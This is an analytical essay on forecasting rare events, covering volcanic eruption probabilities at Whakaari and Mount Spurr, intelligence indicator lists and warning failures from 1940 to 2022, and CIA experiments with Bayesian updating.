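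GeoNet's public statements give a different window for the 2 December judgment. On 15 December, GeoNet (2019) listed thirteen weeks for it and four weeks for an earlier judgment on 29 October. *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption* (Deligne, 2019) repeated these windows three days later. GeoNet almost certainly swapped the two. The default window was thirteen weeks at alert level 1, where Whakaari was in October, and four weeks at level 2, where it was in December. GeoNet's comparison of the likelihoods also fits only a four-week window. It put the likelihood on 15 December, which was 30 to 45% a day, at about 100 times that of early December. The ratio is roughly 85 to 100 if the 2 December estimate of 8 to 14% covered four weeks, and about 300 if it covered thirteen.

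A strong burst of tremor shook Whakaari on the evening of 8 December. The next day the monitoring group voted to keep the alert level at 2, according to court documents reported by 1News in *Court docs reveal alert level vote on day of Whakaari eruption*. The rules at the time did not require a new probability, because the level had not changed and the time window had three weeks left. The scientists had drafted a bulletin but not sent it when the volcano erupted at 2.11 that afternoon, about 16 hours after the burst.

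A newer figure might not have helped the people on the island. GNS Science made these judgments to protect its own staff and did not routinely publish them. According to the court documents, its staff could not go within 520 metres of the vent without special permission, while the GeoNet webcam showed tour groups near the edge of the crater minutes before the eruption. Deligne and colleagues had written in 2018 that the public sometimes had access to places where the institute would not send its scientists.

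The 8 to 14% implies a chance of between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 4,500 that an eruption would begin during any given hour. GNS Science assumed that any eruption would kill anyone at the vent. A common upper limit for risk at work is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, so an hour at the vent carried more risk than that limit allows in a year.

### What one eruption can show about 14%

An eruption should follow about one in seven well-calibrated forecasts of 14%, so this one does not prove the forecast wrong. It is weak evidence that the scientists were right to go above the base rate, because an eruption is seven times as likely at 14% as at 2%. But by the same reasoning, it favours a forecast of 50% over the panel's by a factor of 3.6. An eruption always favours the highest forecast, so a single case can't show whether a forecaster has good judgment or habitually overestimates the risk.

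Testing whether these probabilities are accurate takes many forecasts, which accumulate slowly. A year contains thirteen four-week windows. If the true chance of an eruption were 14% in each, about one year in seven would still pass without one, and if it were 5%, about half of all years would. Telling the two apart takes several years of forecasts at the same level of unrest. GNS Science has made such judgments for Whakaari since early 2013, so a useful record may exist, but outsiders can't score the forecasts without seeing them.

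### Eight days of daily judgments

After the eruption, search and recovery teams had to return to the island, and from 11 December the scientists gave a daily probability of another eruption in the next 24 hours. On 12 December, the day they lowered the alert level to 2, it was still 50–60%, according to Scoop's *Risk of Whakaari/White Island eruption remains high* (2019). The probability fell to 30–45% on 15 December and 20–40% on 18 December, and no second explosion occurred.

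These forecasts are easier to check than the one before the eruption, because there were eight in a row. Each was conditional on no further eruption up to that point, so multiplying the daily chances of no eruption gives the chance of eight quiet days. Even using the lowest eruption probability in each day's range, that chance is only about 4%. Either the quiet days were a fairly unlikely outcome or the forecast probabilities were too high.

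The volcano's record supports the second explanation. Only one of the last four eruptive periods had more than one explosion, in October 2013, when two came within eight days. A simple calculation from that record gives a probability of about 5.5% a day, a tenth of the panel's figure for 12 December. After the eruption of April 2016, the team had used 30% for a week, or about 5% a day.

The scientists had strong evidence that 2019 was different. Tremor rose to very high levels for about four days, steam and mud jetted from the vent, and they concluded that magma was releasing gas close to the surface. They were right about the magma. Observers saw lava in the vent in January, but it had risen without another explosion. The panel seems to have judged the volcano's hidden state correctly but overestimated how often that state leads to an explosion.

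Deligne explained at the time that several processes could set off an eruption, that all were hard to forecast, and that this uncertainty helped keep the likelihood high. That reasoning is doubtful, because uncertainty justifies a wide range but should pull the middle of the range towards the base rate, which was far lower. The scientists may also have estimated high out of caution, consciously or not, because the number affected whether people would risk their lives. They were also used to judging windows of weeks or months and had little practice with a single day.

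A logarithmic score shows how much the eight days worsened the panel's result. It gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability given to what actually happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes on rare events more sharply than the Brier score does. Using the lower ends of its ranges, the panel gets a penalty of 2.5 for having given the eruption 8%, and the quiet days add about 3.3. A forecaster who had stuck to 2% a month throughout gets 3.9 for the eruption and almost nothing afterwards. The panel therefore has the worse total, even though it did better on the eruption, the forecast that mattered most. The total depends heavily on how often the panel made forecasts, since eight daily forecasts from one crisis count for more than a single month-long forecast.

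### A forecaster that runs every ten minutes

If the clearest sign comes 16 hours before an eruption, a weekly meeting will usually miss it. David Dempsey of the University of Auckland and his colleagues built a program that runs every ten minutes. It takes the last 48 hours of tremor data from one seismometer on Whakaari and calculates hundreds of statistical features, such as the strength of any four-hour rhythm. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees whose outputs are combined, then gives a score between 0 and 1 for how closely those features resemble those from the two days before past eruptions. When the score passes a trigger level, the program issues a warning.

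The score is not a probability, so the team estimated one by counting eruptions during and outside warnings. It tested an improved version of the program on data from 2011 to November 2019, each time training it on the other eruptions and leaving out the one being tested. Warnings covered 124 days, or 62 periods of 48 hours. Five eruptions occurred in those periods and one in the other 1,555. The chance of an eruption within 48 hours was therefore 5 in 62, or 8.1%, during a warning and 0.064% outside one. Although no eruption followed within 48 hours more than nine times out of ten, a warning had a likelihood ratio of about 24, making it far stronger evidence than ground deformation in the satellite record.

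Scoop's *Eruption Alert System Would Have Given 16 Hours' Warning At Whakaari* reports the best-known result. The improved program, trained without the 2019 eruption, also issues its warning after the burst of tremor on 8 December. That warning would have meant about a 1 in 12 chance of an eruption within two days. Though an eruption was still unlikely, this is about seven to fourteen times the panel's current 48-hour figure of 0.6 to 1.1%, and a good reason for a member to ask for a new judgment before any boat left for the island.

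The original version did worse in live operation, issuing three warnings from February 2020 to August 2021, all of them false. A swarm of earthquakes 85 km north of Whakaari set off the first and helped to cause the second, and three very large earthquakes to the north-east, up to magnitude 8.1, caused the third. The score rose slowly enough for a person to check the seismograms and see what was wrong. The team then added a filter for distant earthquakes that would have prevented all three warnings. But it designed the filter after seeing these failures, so the changed program strictly needs a new live test. Whakaari did not erupt during those 18 months, so the test could not show whether the program catches eruptions.

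The program can also miss signs that a panel might catch. It missed the April 2016 eruption, which had different seismic precursors, and it doesn't use data on gas or ground movement. After the 2019 explosion it gave at most about 2% a day, while the panel was giving 40 to 60%. The outcome favoured the program's lower figure, but that is little evidence of better judgment, because the program was trained only to recognise what precedes explosions and did not respond to the four days of violent tremor that worried the scientists.

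A probability that jumps every ten minutes is hard for officials to use, so Dempsey's group averages all the forecasts whose 48 hours have not yet run out, giving more weight to the recent ones. This makes the figure steadier but slower to change. The averaging gives up some accuracy to keep users' trust, because a forecast that draws on everything an older one used, plus newer readings, should replace it.

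Seven eruptions at one volcano are very few to learn from. Alberto Ardid and Dempsey have since studied the tremor before 41 eruptions at 24 volcanoes and found patterns that carry over between volcanoes, according to PreventionWeb's *Next-generation forecasting tool for volcanic eruptions*. A volcano that erupts often allows a better live test. SciTechDaily reported that a different automated method flagged 92% of the 24 eruptions on La Réunion, in the Indian Ocean, between 2014 and 2023, from minutes to eight hours ahead and with some false alarms. Agencies still have to choose the trigger level. In *Integrating Transfer Learning and Socio-Economic Value Metrics to Improve Eruption Forecasting*, Ardid, Dempsey and Cronin (2026) propose choosing it by the benefit to society, since a trigger that is right for closing a tourist path may be wrong for keeping out a rescue team.

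### Mount Spurr, 2025

Mount Spurr, a volcano about 120 km west of Anchorage, Alaska, last erupted in 1992, from a side vent called Crater Peak. A long period of unrest in 2004–2006 ended without an eruption. Earthquakes increased again in April 2024. The Alaska Volcano Observatory then published a series of dated judgments, in words instead of numbers, with the indicators behind each.

| 2025 | Earthquakes | Ground movement | Gas | Judgment |
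|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | 125 a week, up from 30 | About 6 cm outward, continuing | Near background in December | No eruption and a Crater Peak eruption equally likely |
| 12 March | Over 100 a week | About 6.5 cm, continuing | Sulphur dioxide up from under 50 to about 450 tonnes a day | Eruption "likely, but not certain" within weeks or months |
| 17 April | 60 to 80 a week | Slowed or paused | No flights since 21 March | Less likely than in March |
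| 28 May | Shallow ones back to about 100 a week | Paused since mid-March | Similar to 2004–2006 | Still declining |
| 29 July | Raised, but falling overall | None since mid-March | Similar to 2004–2006 | Low, but above background |
| 20 August | Falling | None since March | Falling | "Extremely low" |

In February the Alaska Volcano Observatory (2025) also listed a third possibility, an eruption from the summit, which it thought less likely than the other two. If these judgements are taken literally, an eruption of some kind was slightly more likely than not. The earthquakes and swelling ground pointed to new magma, but did not show whether it would reach the surface.

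Gas measurements prompted the change in March. Flights on 7 and 11 March detected the rise in sulphur dioxide, along with high carbon dioxide and new steam at Crater Peak. The observatory published *Likelihood of Mount Spurr eruption in the next few weeks or months* (2025) on 12 March. The observatory inferred that a path towards Crater Peak had opened, and noted that similar carbon dioxide levels had preceded the 2009 eruption of Redoubt, another Alaskan volcano.

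The observatory's *Spurr Information Statement April 17, 2025* (2025) compares gas measurements from three March flights, the last on the 21st, with those from 2004, when Spurr emitted similar amounts but did not erupt. The comparison made the gas weaker evidence of an eruption, as had happened more severely with the volcanic glass from Guadeloupe. Matt Haney, the observatory's head, told Alaska Public Media in *Likelihood of Spurr eruption decreases, researchers say, but uncertainty remains* (2025) that his team was "constantly reassessing" whether the unrest looked more like 1992 or 2004.

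The April statement also distinguishes evidence against an eruption from missing data. Fewer shallow earthquakes and slower ground movement made an eruption less likely. Bad weather had stopped the gas flights, which made the outcome less certain but was not evidence either way. Satellites had detected no sulphur dioxide since 3 April, but the observatory rightly gave this little weight because cloud was the most likely reason.

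In May the indicators conflicted. Shallow earthquakes had returned to their March rate, but the ground had stopped swelling, which suggested that the magma had stalled. The Alaska Volcano Observatory trusted the second sign and lowered its estimate again. This choice was not obvious, since the swelling had also paused in autumn 2024 and then resumed. The *Spurr Information Statement July 29th 2025* (2025) explains that two more months without ground movement made the case for a stall much stronger. On 20 August the observatory announced in its *AVO/USGS Volcanic Activity Notice* (2025) that the magma had stopped rising, and lowered the alert level to normal.

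That was the only change of level in the sequence. From February until then, the level had stayed at "advisory", the second of four steps, while the judged chance of an eruption went from even odds to likely in March and then to low. Anyone who followed only the level would have missed both changes. Alaska's levels are partly forecasts, unlike New Zealand's, but the observatory had said it would raise this one only if an eruption seemed likely within hours or days.

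No eruption had occurred by August, but that does not show that "likely" was a mistake in March. It is hard to say what would have shown it, because "weeks or months" has no end date and "likely" could mean 55% or 85%. In February the observatory had put the chance of an eruption at about even. If "likely" meant 70%, the new gas readings had a likelihood ratio of only a little over 2, which seems reasonable for a sign that had also appeared in 2004. The February estimate is easier to question, because the observatory wrote in May that most intrusions of magma never reach the surface, and this was just as true in February.

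## How indicator lists work in strategic warning

Unlike volcanologists, intelligence analysts have to deal with deliberate deception. The governments they watch hide some preparations for war, fake others and sometimes change their minds the day before an attack. The analysts' main tool is the indicator list, which Cynthia Grabo, a US government warning analyst for three decades, described in a classified textbook in the early 1970s. A shorter version was later released as *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002).

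Analysts list in advance the steps a state would have to take before attacking. They ask intelligence collectors to look for each step, and the analysts watch for changes and judge the whole pattern. An *indicator* is a step that analysts expect in theory, such as a call-up of reservists. An *indication* is evidence that the step is happening, such as a report that the reservists of a particular town have left for barracks. If analysts have no indication for an item on the list, either the step has not happened or nobody has seen it.

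Indicator lists are meant to provide strategic warning, which *Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1987) defines as warning early enough for leaders to take countermeasures. Tactical warning comes when an attack has begun or is too close to call off, and it mainly helps commanders in the field.

### Building a list

US agencies began compiling indicator lists in about 1948, with a focus on the Soviet Union. The compilers started with an attack and worked back to the steps that must come before it. Any army needs supplies, units in position and an order to attack, so the list begins with those. Knowledge of a particular army adds more specific indicators. For example, if a unit's mobilisation plan is to take trucks from a local business, the removal of those trucks is an indicator. The best material comes from the state's last real operation, because when a crisis fades, analysts can't be sure which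 steps were preparations for war. Relying on a past operation also means that the list fits the previous war better than the next one.

By the early 1960s the National Indications Center, a joint staff of the US intelligence agencies, had a list of 123 indicators. According to Ramsey and Boerner's *A Study in Indications Methodology*, 28 concerned long-range strike forces, 62 other military activity and 33 civilian life. Even a major war would involve only a fraction of the items on such a list, and analysts would see only some of those, so anyone who waits for most of the items to appear will wait too long.

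The agencies also gave up sorting items into early and late steps. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May. In 1956, Soviet forces took a few days to make all their preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt.

Grabo gives most weight to steps that are expensive to fake. A government can cheaply threaten its neighbour in the press or move a few regiments. Calling up half a million reservists for long service takes workers out of the economy, and few governments do it for show. Because of this cost, a government is less likely to take the step when it is not planning a war, which raises the step's likelihood ratio. But a state that fears an attack will also mobilise, so a costly step shows that a government is serious, but not that it will strike first.

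### Sorting good items from bad

Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, two former US intelligence officers, included a simple check called the Indicators Validator in their textbook of analytic techniques. *Indicators* (2012), a training presentation by Pherson's firm, Pherson Associates, sets out the steps. The analyst lists mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a table and candidate signs down the side, then rates how likely each sign is to appear if each scenario is true, from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". The analyst removes signs that are unlikely in few or none of the scenarios and puts the most diagnostic at the top. Each sign also needs careful wording, since "nervous" behaviour, for example, is a poor indicator until somebody defines it.

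Suppose a state has gathered forces near a neighbour. It may be holding an exercise (prior probability 60%), applying pressure without meaning to attack (30%) or preparing to invade (10%). The percentages in the table are illustrative values for the Validator's verbal ratings.

| Sign | If exercise | If pressure only | If invasion | Probability of invasion after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat units move to the border | Highly likely (95%) | Highly likely (95%) | Highly likely (95%) | 10% |
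| Threats in the state press | Unlikely (20%) | Likely (80%) | Likely (80%) | 18% |
| Reservists kept past the legal peacetime limit | Highly unlikely (5%) | Unlikely (20%) | Likely (80%) | 47% |

For the last row, multiplying each prior by its percentage gives 3, 6 and 8, so the probability of invasion is 8/17, or about 47%. Troop movements leave the probability of invasion at 10%, even if more satellite images confirm them. Threats help to rule out an exercise but leave the odds between pressure and invasion at 3 to 1. Evidence about the reservists helps to distinguish all three hypotheses. If analysts establish that the reservists went home on time, the probability of invasion falls to about 2%.

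An item's diagnostic value depends on which hypotheses are in the table. If the table had a fourth column for "nothing unusual is going on", troop movements would become informative again. Striking them off the list for good is therefore a mistake, because they are useful earlier in the crisis.

Ramsey and Boerner had tried something similar half a century earlier. Five judges rated 28 items from the list against seven hypotheses, from surprise attack to diplomatic crisis, on a scale from −2 to +2. They agreed closely on many items and hardly at all on others. Their written reasons showed that some of the disagreement came from different readings of the hypotheses, much as the volcanologists at Whakaari had disagreed about what counted as a high rate of earthquakes. Ramsey and Boerner then averaged the ratings for eight of the items. The averages for limited war and guerrilla warfare were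 nearly the same, so those items would do little to distinguish the two.

The judges rated how far each item supported a hypothesis. Users of the Validator instead estimate how likely the item is if the hypothesis is true, as experts do for a Bayesian network. Ramsey and Boerner also combined the ratings statistically into a chart, but misread it. They attributed limited war's position on the chart to a standdown of tactical aircraft (grounding them for maintenance). A reader pointed out in a letter, *Study in Indications Methodology*, that the judges had counted a standdown as evidence *against* limited war.

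### From items to a judgment

Grabo insists that ticking off items on a list has never produced a warning. One reason is that many items share a cause, as the signs of rising magma do. A single secret decision may lead to a call-up, cancelled leave and a change in propaganda.

Her own tool was a chronology that listed each event under the date it happened, not the date the report arrived. An analyst may then see that events reported weeks apart all followed one meeting of the leadership. She also asked five questions about the government. Is it committed to its objective? Could force achieve it? Are its assembled forces large enough? Have the political options run out? Is the risk tolerable? If every answer is yes, an attack is probable. Counting tanks helps answer only one or two of these questions, and the others require judging what the leaders want and believe.

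### Exercise or invasion: Czechoslovakia in 1968

In 1968 the communist government of Czechoslovakia loosened its political controls, and Soviet leaders feared losing their hold on the country. During July and August the Soviet Union announced a series of military exercises in its western regions and in Eastern Europe. Grabo says none of them was genuine and the only activity was the build-up for an invasion. Exercises are the usual cover story because they explain large troop movements, which a government can't hide. Genuine exercises normally rehearse parts of a war plan on a small scale, so analysts look for steps that no exercise would need.

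By about 1 August the deployments looked complete, and US analysts concluded that Soviet forces were highly ready to invade. After the two governments reached a shaky political agreement, US assessments began to put less stress on the threat, although the troops stayed where they were and preparations continued. The invasion began shortly before midnight on 20 August.

The analysts had read too much into two quiet weeks. Grabo quotes figures showing that about 44% of 162 planned attack dates slipped. Even an analyst who knew the planned date exactly should therefore multiply the odds of an attack by 0.44 when that date passes quietly, which would lower a 60% probability to about 40%. An analyst who has only guessed the date should lower the probability by less. The US warning committee made the same mistake in 1950. In the week before American forces first met Chinese troops in the Korean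 War, it reported a growing probability that China had decided to stay out.

The agencies also never said that an invasion of Czechoslovakia was probable, only that Soviet forces were able to invade, which would be true whether or not they did. Grabo later asked a senior intelligence officer why nobody had gone further, and he said it was the fear of being wrong. After the invasion, officials worried for some time that Romania would be next, although there was almost no sign of a build-up on its border. The evidence was far weaker than it had been for Czechoslovakia, but officials were more alarmed by it.

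### Preconception: October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. A course text from the U.S. Army Intelligence Center lists what was visible beforehand on the Egyptian side of the Suez Canal: more military activity, bulldozers cutting roads through the dunes, and bridging equipment. Ships had also arrived from the Soviet Union, and United Nations observers had been asked to leave the canal area. The text is too confident in concluding that these signs should have led analysts to deduce that an attack was imminent, because Egypt had announced an exercise, and an army practising a canal crossing needs roads and bridges. The request to the observers is much harder to explain as part of an exercise, so it deserved more weight than the other signs.

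Israeli military intelligence discounted all of it because it believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The belief had a sound basis in earlier Egyptian thinking, but President Sadat had since dropped the condition. On 5 October military intelligence still rated war unlikely.

A firm preconception works like a very low prior. If an analyst puts the chance of war at 1 in 1,000, signs with a combined likelihood ratio of 50 raise it to only about 5%. Arguing over each sign will not help much, because the error is in the initial estimate. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, argues in his foreword to *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) that analysts too often interpret new information through their existing model instead of using it to test the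 model's premises. For Israel, testing the premises would have meant asking what Egypt would do differently if it no longer thought it needed the aircraft.

Expertise gives little protection against dismissing warning signs. Grabo recalls that China specialists most resisted the idea that China would enter the Korean War, and that Soviet specialists were the least willing to believe that Moscow would put missiles in Cuba. She thinks that experts become attached to their views. They may also have had more evidence of each country's past behavior, which was a good guide until the policy changed.

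### Deception and gaps in collection

Deception can reverse the meaning of an indicator. On the weekend before Israel's surprise attack on Egypt in June 1967, several thousand Israeli soldiers went on leave. An analyst whose list included "cancellation of leave" would have found this reassuring, as Israel intended. A likelihood ratio estimated from earlier crises holds only while the other side does not know, or does not care, that analysts are watching that sign. Pherson Associates warn that criminals and other targets also learn the indicators and adapt.

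Even genuine secret documents can mislead. In November 1941 the Japanese navy issued a war plan that accurately described the coming attacks on the Philippines and South-East Asia, but the navy passed on the Pearl Harbor part only by word of mouth. Barton Whaley, whose study of military deception Grabo relies on, found that deceivers almost always succeed, even against victims who are themselves skilled at deception. Failed ruses probably leave fewer traces for historians, so the true success rate may be lower. However, Grabo notes that a large build-up is very hard to conceal. Deception more often hides the time and place of an attack than the preparations for it.

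Sometimes the evidence is missing altogether. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops to Cuba, with tanks and whole missile regiments. Western agencies detected no preparations inside the Soviet Union and noticed the deployment only once the ships were at sea. In August 1961 Western intelligence collection in East Berlin was thought to be better than anywhere else in the communist world. The available signs suggested that East Germany would cut off access to Berlin from its own territory, but it closed the border through the middle of the city instead. Confidence in the collection made the surprise worse, because everyone assumed such a plan would leak.

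Such gaps are easy to overlook in quiet periods. Grabo estimates that things are normal about 95% of the time, so a daily report that nothing unusual is happening will nearly always be right, even if no information came in that day. Readers may take a long run of correct reports as proof that the agency would notice a change.

### False alarms

Hitler is said to have postponed his attack on Western Europe 29 times. Colonel Hans Oster, a senior German intelligence officer who opposed him, told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin about nearly every date, including the final one, 10 May 1940. Oster's earlier reports had been accurate when he gave them, but Hitler had then postponed the attack. By May the Dutch had stopped believing the warnings, and they did not alert their forces. The Belgians had also received many warnings, but they did alert theirs.

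Worthless reports can do the same damage. For at least a year before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American agencies received about one report a month naming a date for the attack, so they had no reason to treat the one for June differently. Grabo suspects that North Korean or Soviet intelligence planted many of these reports, which would have been an easy way to make the agencies stop taking such warnings seriously.

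Analysts can also lose credibility by issuing a correct warning too early. In October 1969 US intelligence forecast a major North Vietnamese offensive in Laos and repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it, mainly because readers had begun to question it. Analysts renewed the warning in January, and the offensive came in mid-February. Grabo concludes that analysts should say whether an attack is probable and avoid naming a day. This protects their credibility, but the forecast is hard to score without a time window. She does suggest giving a range of dates when officials press for timing.

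Caution produces some false alarms. Grabo argues that even a 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have been enough for commanders to disperse the fleet, since dispersing ships is a minor disruption compared with losing them. Officials who act on such odds will usually see nothing happen, and they are more likely to keep trusting the warnings if someone tells them beforehand to expect this.

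### Ukraine, 2021–2022

Russia massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, then announced a withdrawal but left much of the equipment behind. A larger build-up began that autumn.

| Date | Public judgment |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | US officials tell the *Washington Post* that Russia is planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly early in 2022 |
| 19 January 2022 | President Biden says his guess is that Russia will "move in" |
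| 28 January | Bruno Kahl, head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, tells Reuters that Russia is ready to attack but has not decided to |
| 28 January | President Zelensky of Ukraine says the threat is no greater than in the previous spring and complains of panic |
| 11 February | Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, says an invasion could begin any day, but not that Russia has made a final decision |
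| 18 February | Biden says he is convinced that President Putin has decided, and expects an attack within days |
| 24 February | Russia invades |

A government that only wanted to apply pressure would also have sent troops, so their number could not show whether Russia planned to invade. According to the *Washington Post*'s later reconstruction, American officials were persuaded in the autumn by satellite images, intercepted communications and human sources that together pointed to a war plan. Later signs were harder to explain as an exercise. In late January US officials told Reuters that Russia had moved supplies of blood towards the border. Stored blood lasts only weeks, so moving it for a bluff would be wasteful. Ukraine's deputy defence minister denied the report. Russian troops also held an exercise in Belarus that was due to end on 20 February. That day Belarus announced that the exercise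 would continue, and four days later Russian forces advanced on Kyiv from Belarus.

European services saw much the same build-up but reached a different conclusion. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March that his services had expected Russia to suffer enormous losses in conquering Ukraine and thought it had other options. They were right about the losses but wrongly assumed that Putin expected them too. Grabo calls this error "mirror-imaging", or expecting foreign leaders to reason as the analyst would. The Americans judged Putin's intention correctly, although many of them expected Kyiv to fall within days. That error did not undermine their forecast of an invasion, because Putin apparently made it too.

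The services also did not all have the same evidence. The United States and Britain shared many of their conclusions about Russian plans but protected their sources, so allies had to decide how far to trust those conclusions. Memories of the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons in 2003 made that harder, as did the previous spring's build-up, which had ended without an attack.

News reports had named 16 February as the likely date for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On the 15th, Russia announced that some units were returning to base, and the 16th passed quietly. The situation resembled August 1968, before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, but American officials did not relax, and on the 18th Biden gave his firmest warning. A forecast of an invasion by the end of February would count as correct, even though a forecast of one by the 16th would not.

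### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning of war, unlike a warning of an eruption, can change the chance of the event, because the adversary may react to how the warned government responds. Grabo notes that mobilising may deter an attack. It may also frighten the adversary into striking first. If deterrence works, the absence of an attack attracts no attention, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

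Israel faced this problem in 1973. It mobilised in May, at considerable expense, after reports that Egypt was about to attack, and no attack came. The head of military intelligence had judged war unlikely, so the quiet outcome strengthened his position before October. But nobody could be sure whether he had been right or whether the mobilisation had helped deter Egypt. In February 2022 the United States announced that Russia was planning to film a staged Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invading. Publishing such a plan may lead the planners to abandon it, which makes it very hard to prove that the plan existed.

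Suppose an attack has a 60% chance if the threatened state does nothing and a 30% chance if it mobilises. An analyst correctly says 60%, and the government mobilises. The analyst's expected Brier score is now 0.30, worse than the 0.21 expected for a rival who said 30%, even though the analyst's warning did some good. Such responses also distort the record of past cases. Signs that provoke the strongest response will seem to have produced the most false alarms, so anyone who estimates their likelihood ratios from that record will set them too low.

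Analysts can reduce the problem by giving two forecasts, one for each course of action, and scoring only the one whose condition came true, which leaves the other untested. Cases in which officials ignored a warning can fill part of the gap, but they are a biased sample because officials are more likely to ignore warnings that seem less convincing.

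## What happened when analysts updated with numbers

An analyst who uses an indicator list still has to judge how much the indications together change the probability of an attack. In 1967 the CIA began trials that used Bayes' rule for this step. Analysts estimated only how probable each piece of evidence was if an attack was coming and if it was not, and their estimates were then combined using the rule.

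Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* traces the idea to experiments at the University of Michigan. Students drew poker chips from a box that was either 60% red and 40% blue or the reverse. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red box by 1.5, and each blue chip divides them by 1.5, so 12 red chips and 8 blue ones give odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. The students adjusted their odds in the right direction but not far enough. In another experiment, people read a fictional scenario and estimated how much more likely each event would be before various kinds of war than in peacetime. When their own ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 for war, they typically said 2 to 1.

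The students were plainly too cautious with the chips, because each draw was independent. The war scenario is harder to judge, because several of its events may have shared a cause. People who said 2 to 1 may have been too cautious, or may have sensibly avoided counting that cause twice.

### Cuba in 1962, replayed

In the summer of 1967 the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence applied the method to the months before the Cuban missile crisis. The team compared the hypothesis that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba with the hypothesis that it would send only other arms. They set the odds of a missile shipment at 1 to 10 as of January 1962. The Soviet Union had never sent such missiles to any foreign country, and aerial photographs had failed to confirm more than 200 missile reports from agents and refugees.

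Many of the reports in 1962 came from sources of doubtful reliability, so the team changed the formula to

R = P × Lʳ

where r is the probability that the report is accurate. If r is 1, the likelihood ratio L counts in full. If r is 0, Lʳ equals 1 and the report has no effect. Zlotnick gives the figures for two pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio for missiles | Reliability | Odds multiplied by |
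|---|---|---|---|
| Friction between Cuban and Soviet communists | 1 to 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Cubans hint at new military strength by September | 1.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.22 |

Together these two items would raise the probability of missiles only from 9.1% to 9.6%. With all the evidence up to mid-September 1962, the odds of missiles were 1 to 3 (25%). An official estimate published that month also judged the missiles unlikely. By the end of the first week of October, about a week before American aircraft photographed the missile sites, the odds were even (50%).

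Everyone involved in 1967 knew that the missiles had been there, which makes the result less impressive than it looks. Reaching even odds from a start of 1 to 10 takes a combined ratio of ten, and ten ratios that were each inflated by a quarter would alone multiply to about 9.3. The starting odds also mattered a great deal, because the reports covered only a few distinct subjects. If the team had started at 1 to 100, the same evidence would have brought the odds only to 1 to 10 by October. Zlotnick therefore suggests that an analyst might do best to report how far the evidence has shifted the odds, and to repeat the calculation with several sets of figures.

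### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes a trial in which six senior analysts from six CIA offices followed the question through September. The trial avoided hindsight because the outcome was not yet known. On 30 August the analysts put the chance of an attack at 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%.

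Each week the analysts gave a new overall probability in the usual way. They also listed the events of the past week that had influenced them, such as the Soviet army not calling up reservists. The organisers merged the lists and removed duplicates. Each analyst then estimated how likely each event was to have really happened, and how probable it would be if an attack were coming and if one were not. The organisers calculated a second probability from these answers and used it as the prior for the following week.

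No attack came. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability had always been lower than the intuitive one, so it was closer to the outcome. For the sixth, who had started at 85%, it was always higher. This is weak evidence for the method, because anything that lowered the analysts' probabilities would have brought them closer to the outcome in a month without an attack. Chance alone would favour the method for at least five of six independent analysts 11% of the time, and these analysts were not independent, since they rated the same events and faced the same outcome.

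The hypothesis was also loosely worded. Fisk describes it variously as an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capability, a nuclear attack and the outbreak of war. A call-up of reservists is much more likely before a land war than before an air strike on a few nuclear sites, so the analysts may have given ratios for different events.

Fisk values the calculation for the record it leaves and does not claim that it forecasts better. Before the trial, the analysts had accused one another of overlooking crucial facts, and nobody could check who had considered what. The record let anyone see that the analyst who started at 85% thought Soviet premier Kosygin's September visit to Peking was irrelevant, while another took it as a strong sign that there would be no war. Two participants wrote that the meetings had also exposed them to evidence and arguments from other offices that they might otherwise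 have missed.

### Regular reports on the Middle East

In the mid-1970s the CIA's Office of Political Research used the method in regular reports for officials. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes three series, on a North Vietnamese offensive, on war between the Soviet Union and China, and on war between Israel and its neighbours. The series on Israel ran from autumn 1974 to June 1976. Its four hypotheses were that Syria planned to attack Israel within 30 days, that Israel planned to attack an Arab state, that Egypt planned to renounce its disengagement agreement with Israel, and that none of them planned major hostilities. The analysts initially gave the fourth hypothesis a probability of 70% to 95%.

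On the first day of each round, every analyst submitted items of evidence they thought relevant, and a coordinator combined them into one list without names. By the next day, each analyst had privately judged how probable every item was under each hypothesis. Printing took about two more days, which made the reports too slow for a crisis.

Schweitzer works through one update with just two hypotheses. An analyst gives a 10% chance that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria. Israel's finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks he would be 99% likely to say this if an offensive was planned and 80% likely if it was not. The new probability is

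0.10 × 0.99 / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.099 / 0.819 = 12%

The likelihood ratio is about 1.24, so the remark changes little. Schweitzer counts it as an advantage that many small items can outweigh a large one, but this is also a danger when the items overlap. Ten such remarks would raise the probability from 10% to 48% if the analyst treated them as independent, though they might only show that the minister was worried about his budget. The organisers told analysts to rate only one of any items they thought overlapped, which left each analyst to judge whether items did.

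The feared hostilities did not occur in any of the three series. Schweitzer found that the calculated probabilities moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' own opinions did, but he acknowledges that the method's value for predicting a war remained unknown. He also argues that when the probability of war rises and no war follows, the forecast "cannot really be considered 'wrong.'" That is fair for a single forecast, but a Brier score could have measured the accuracy of two years of regular forecasts. Scoring was harder than it needed to be because the hypotheses concerned what governments planned rather than what they did.

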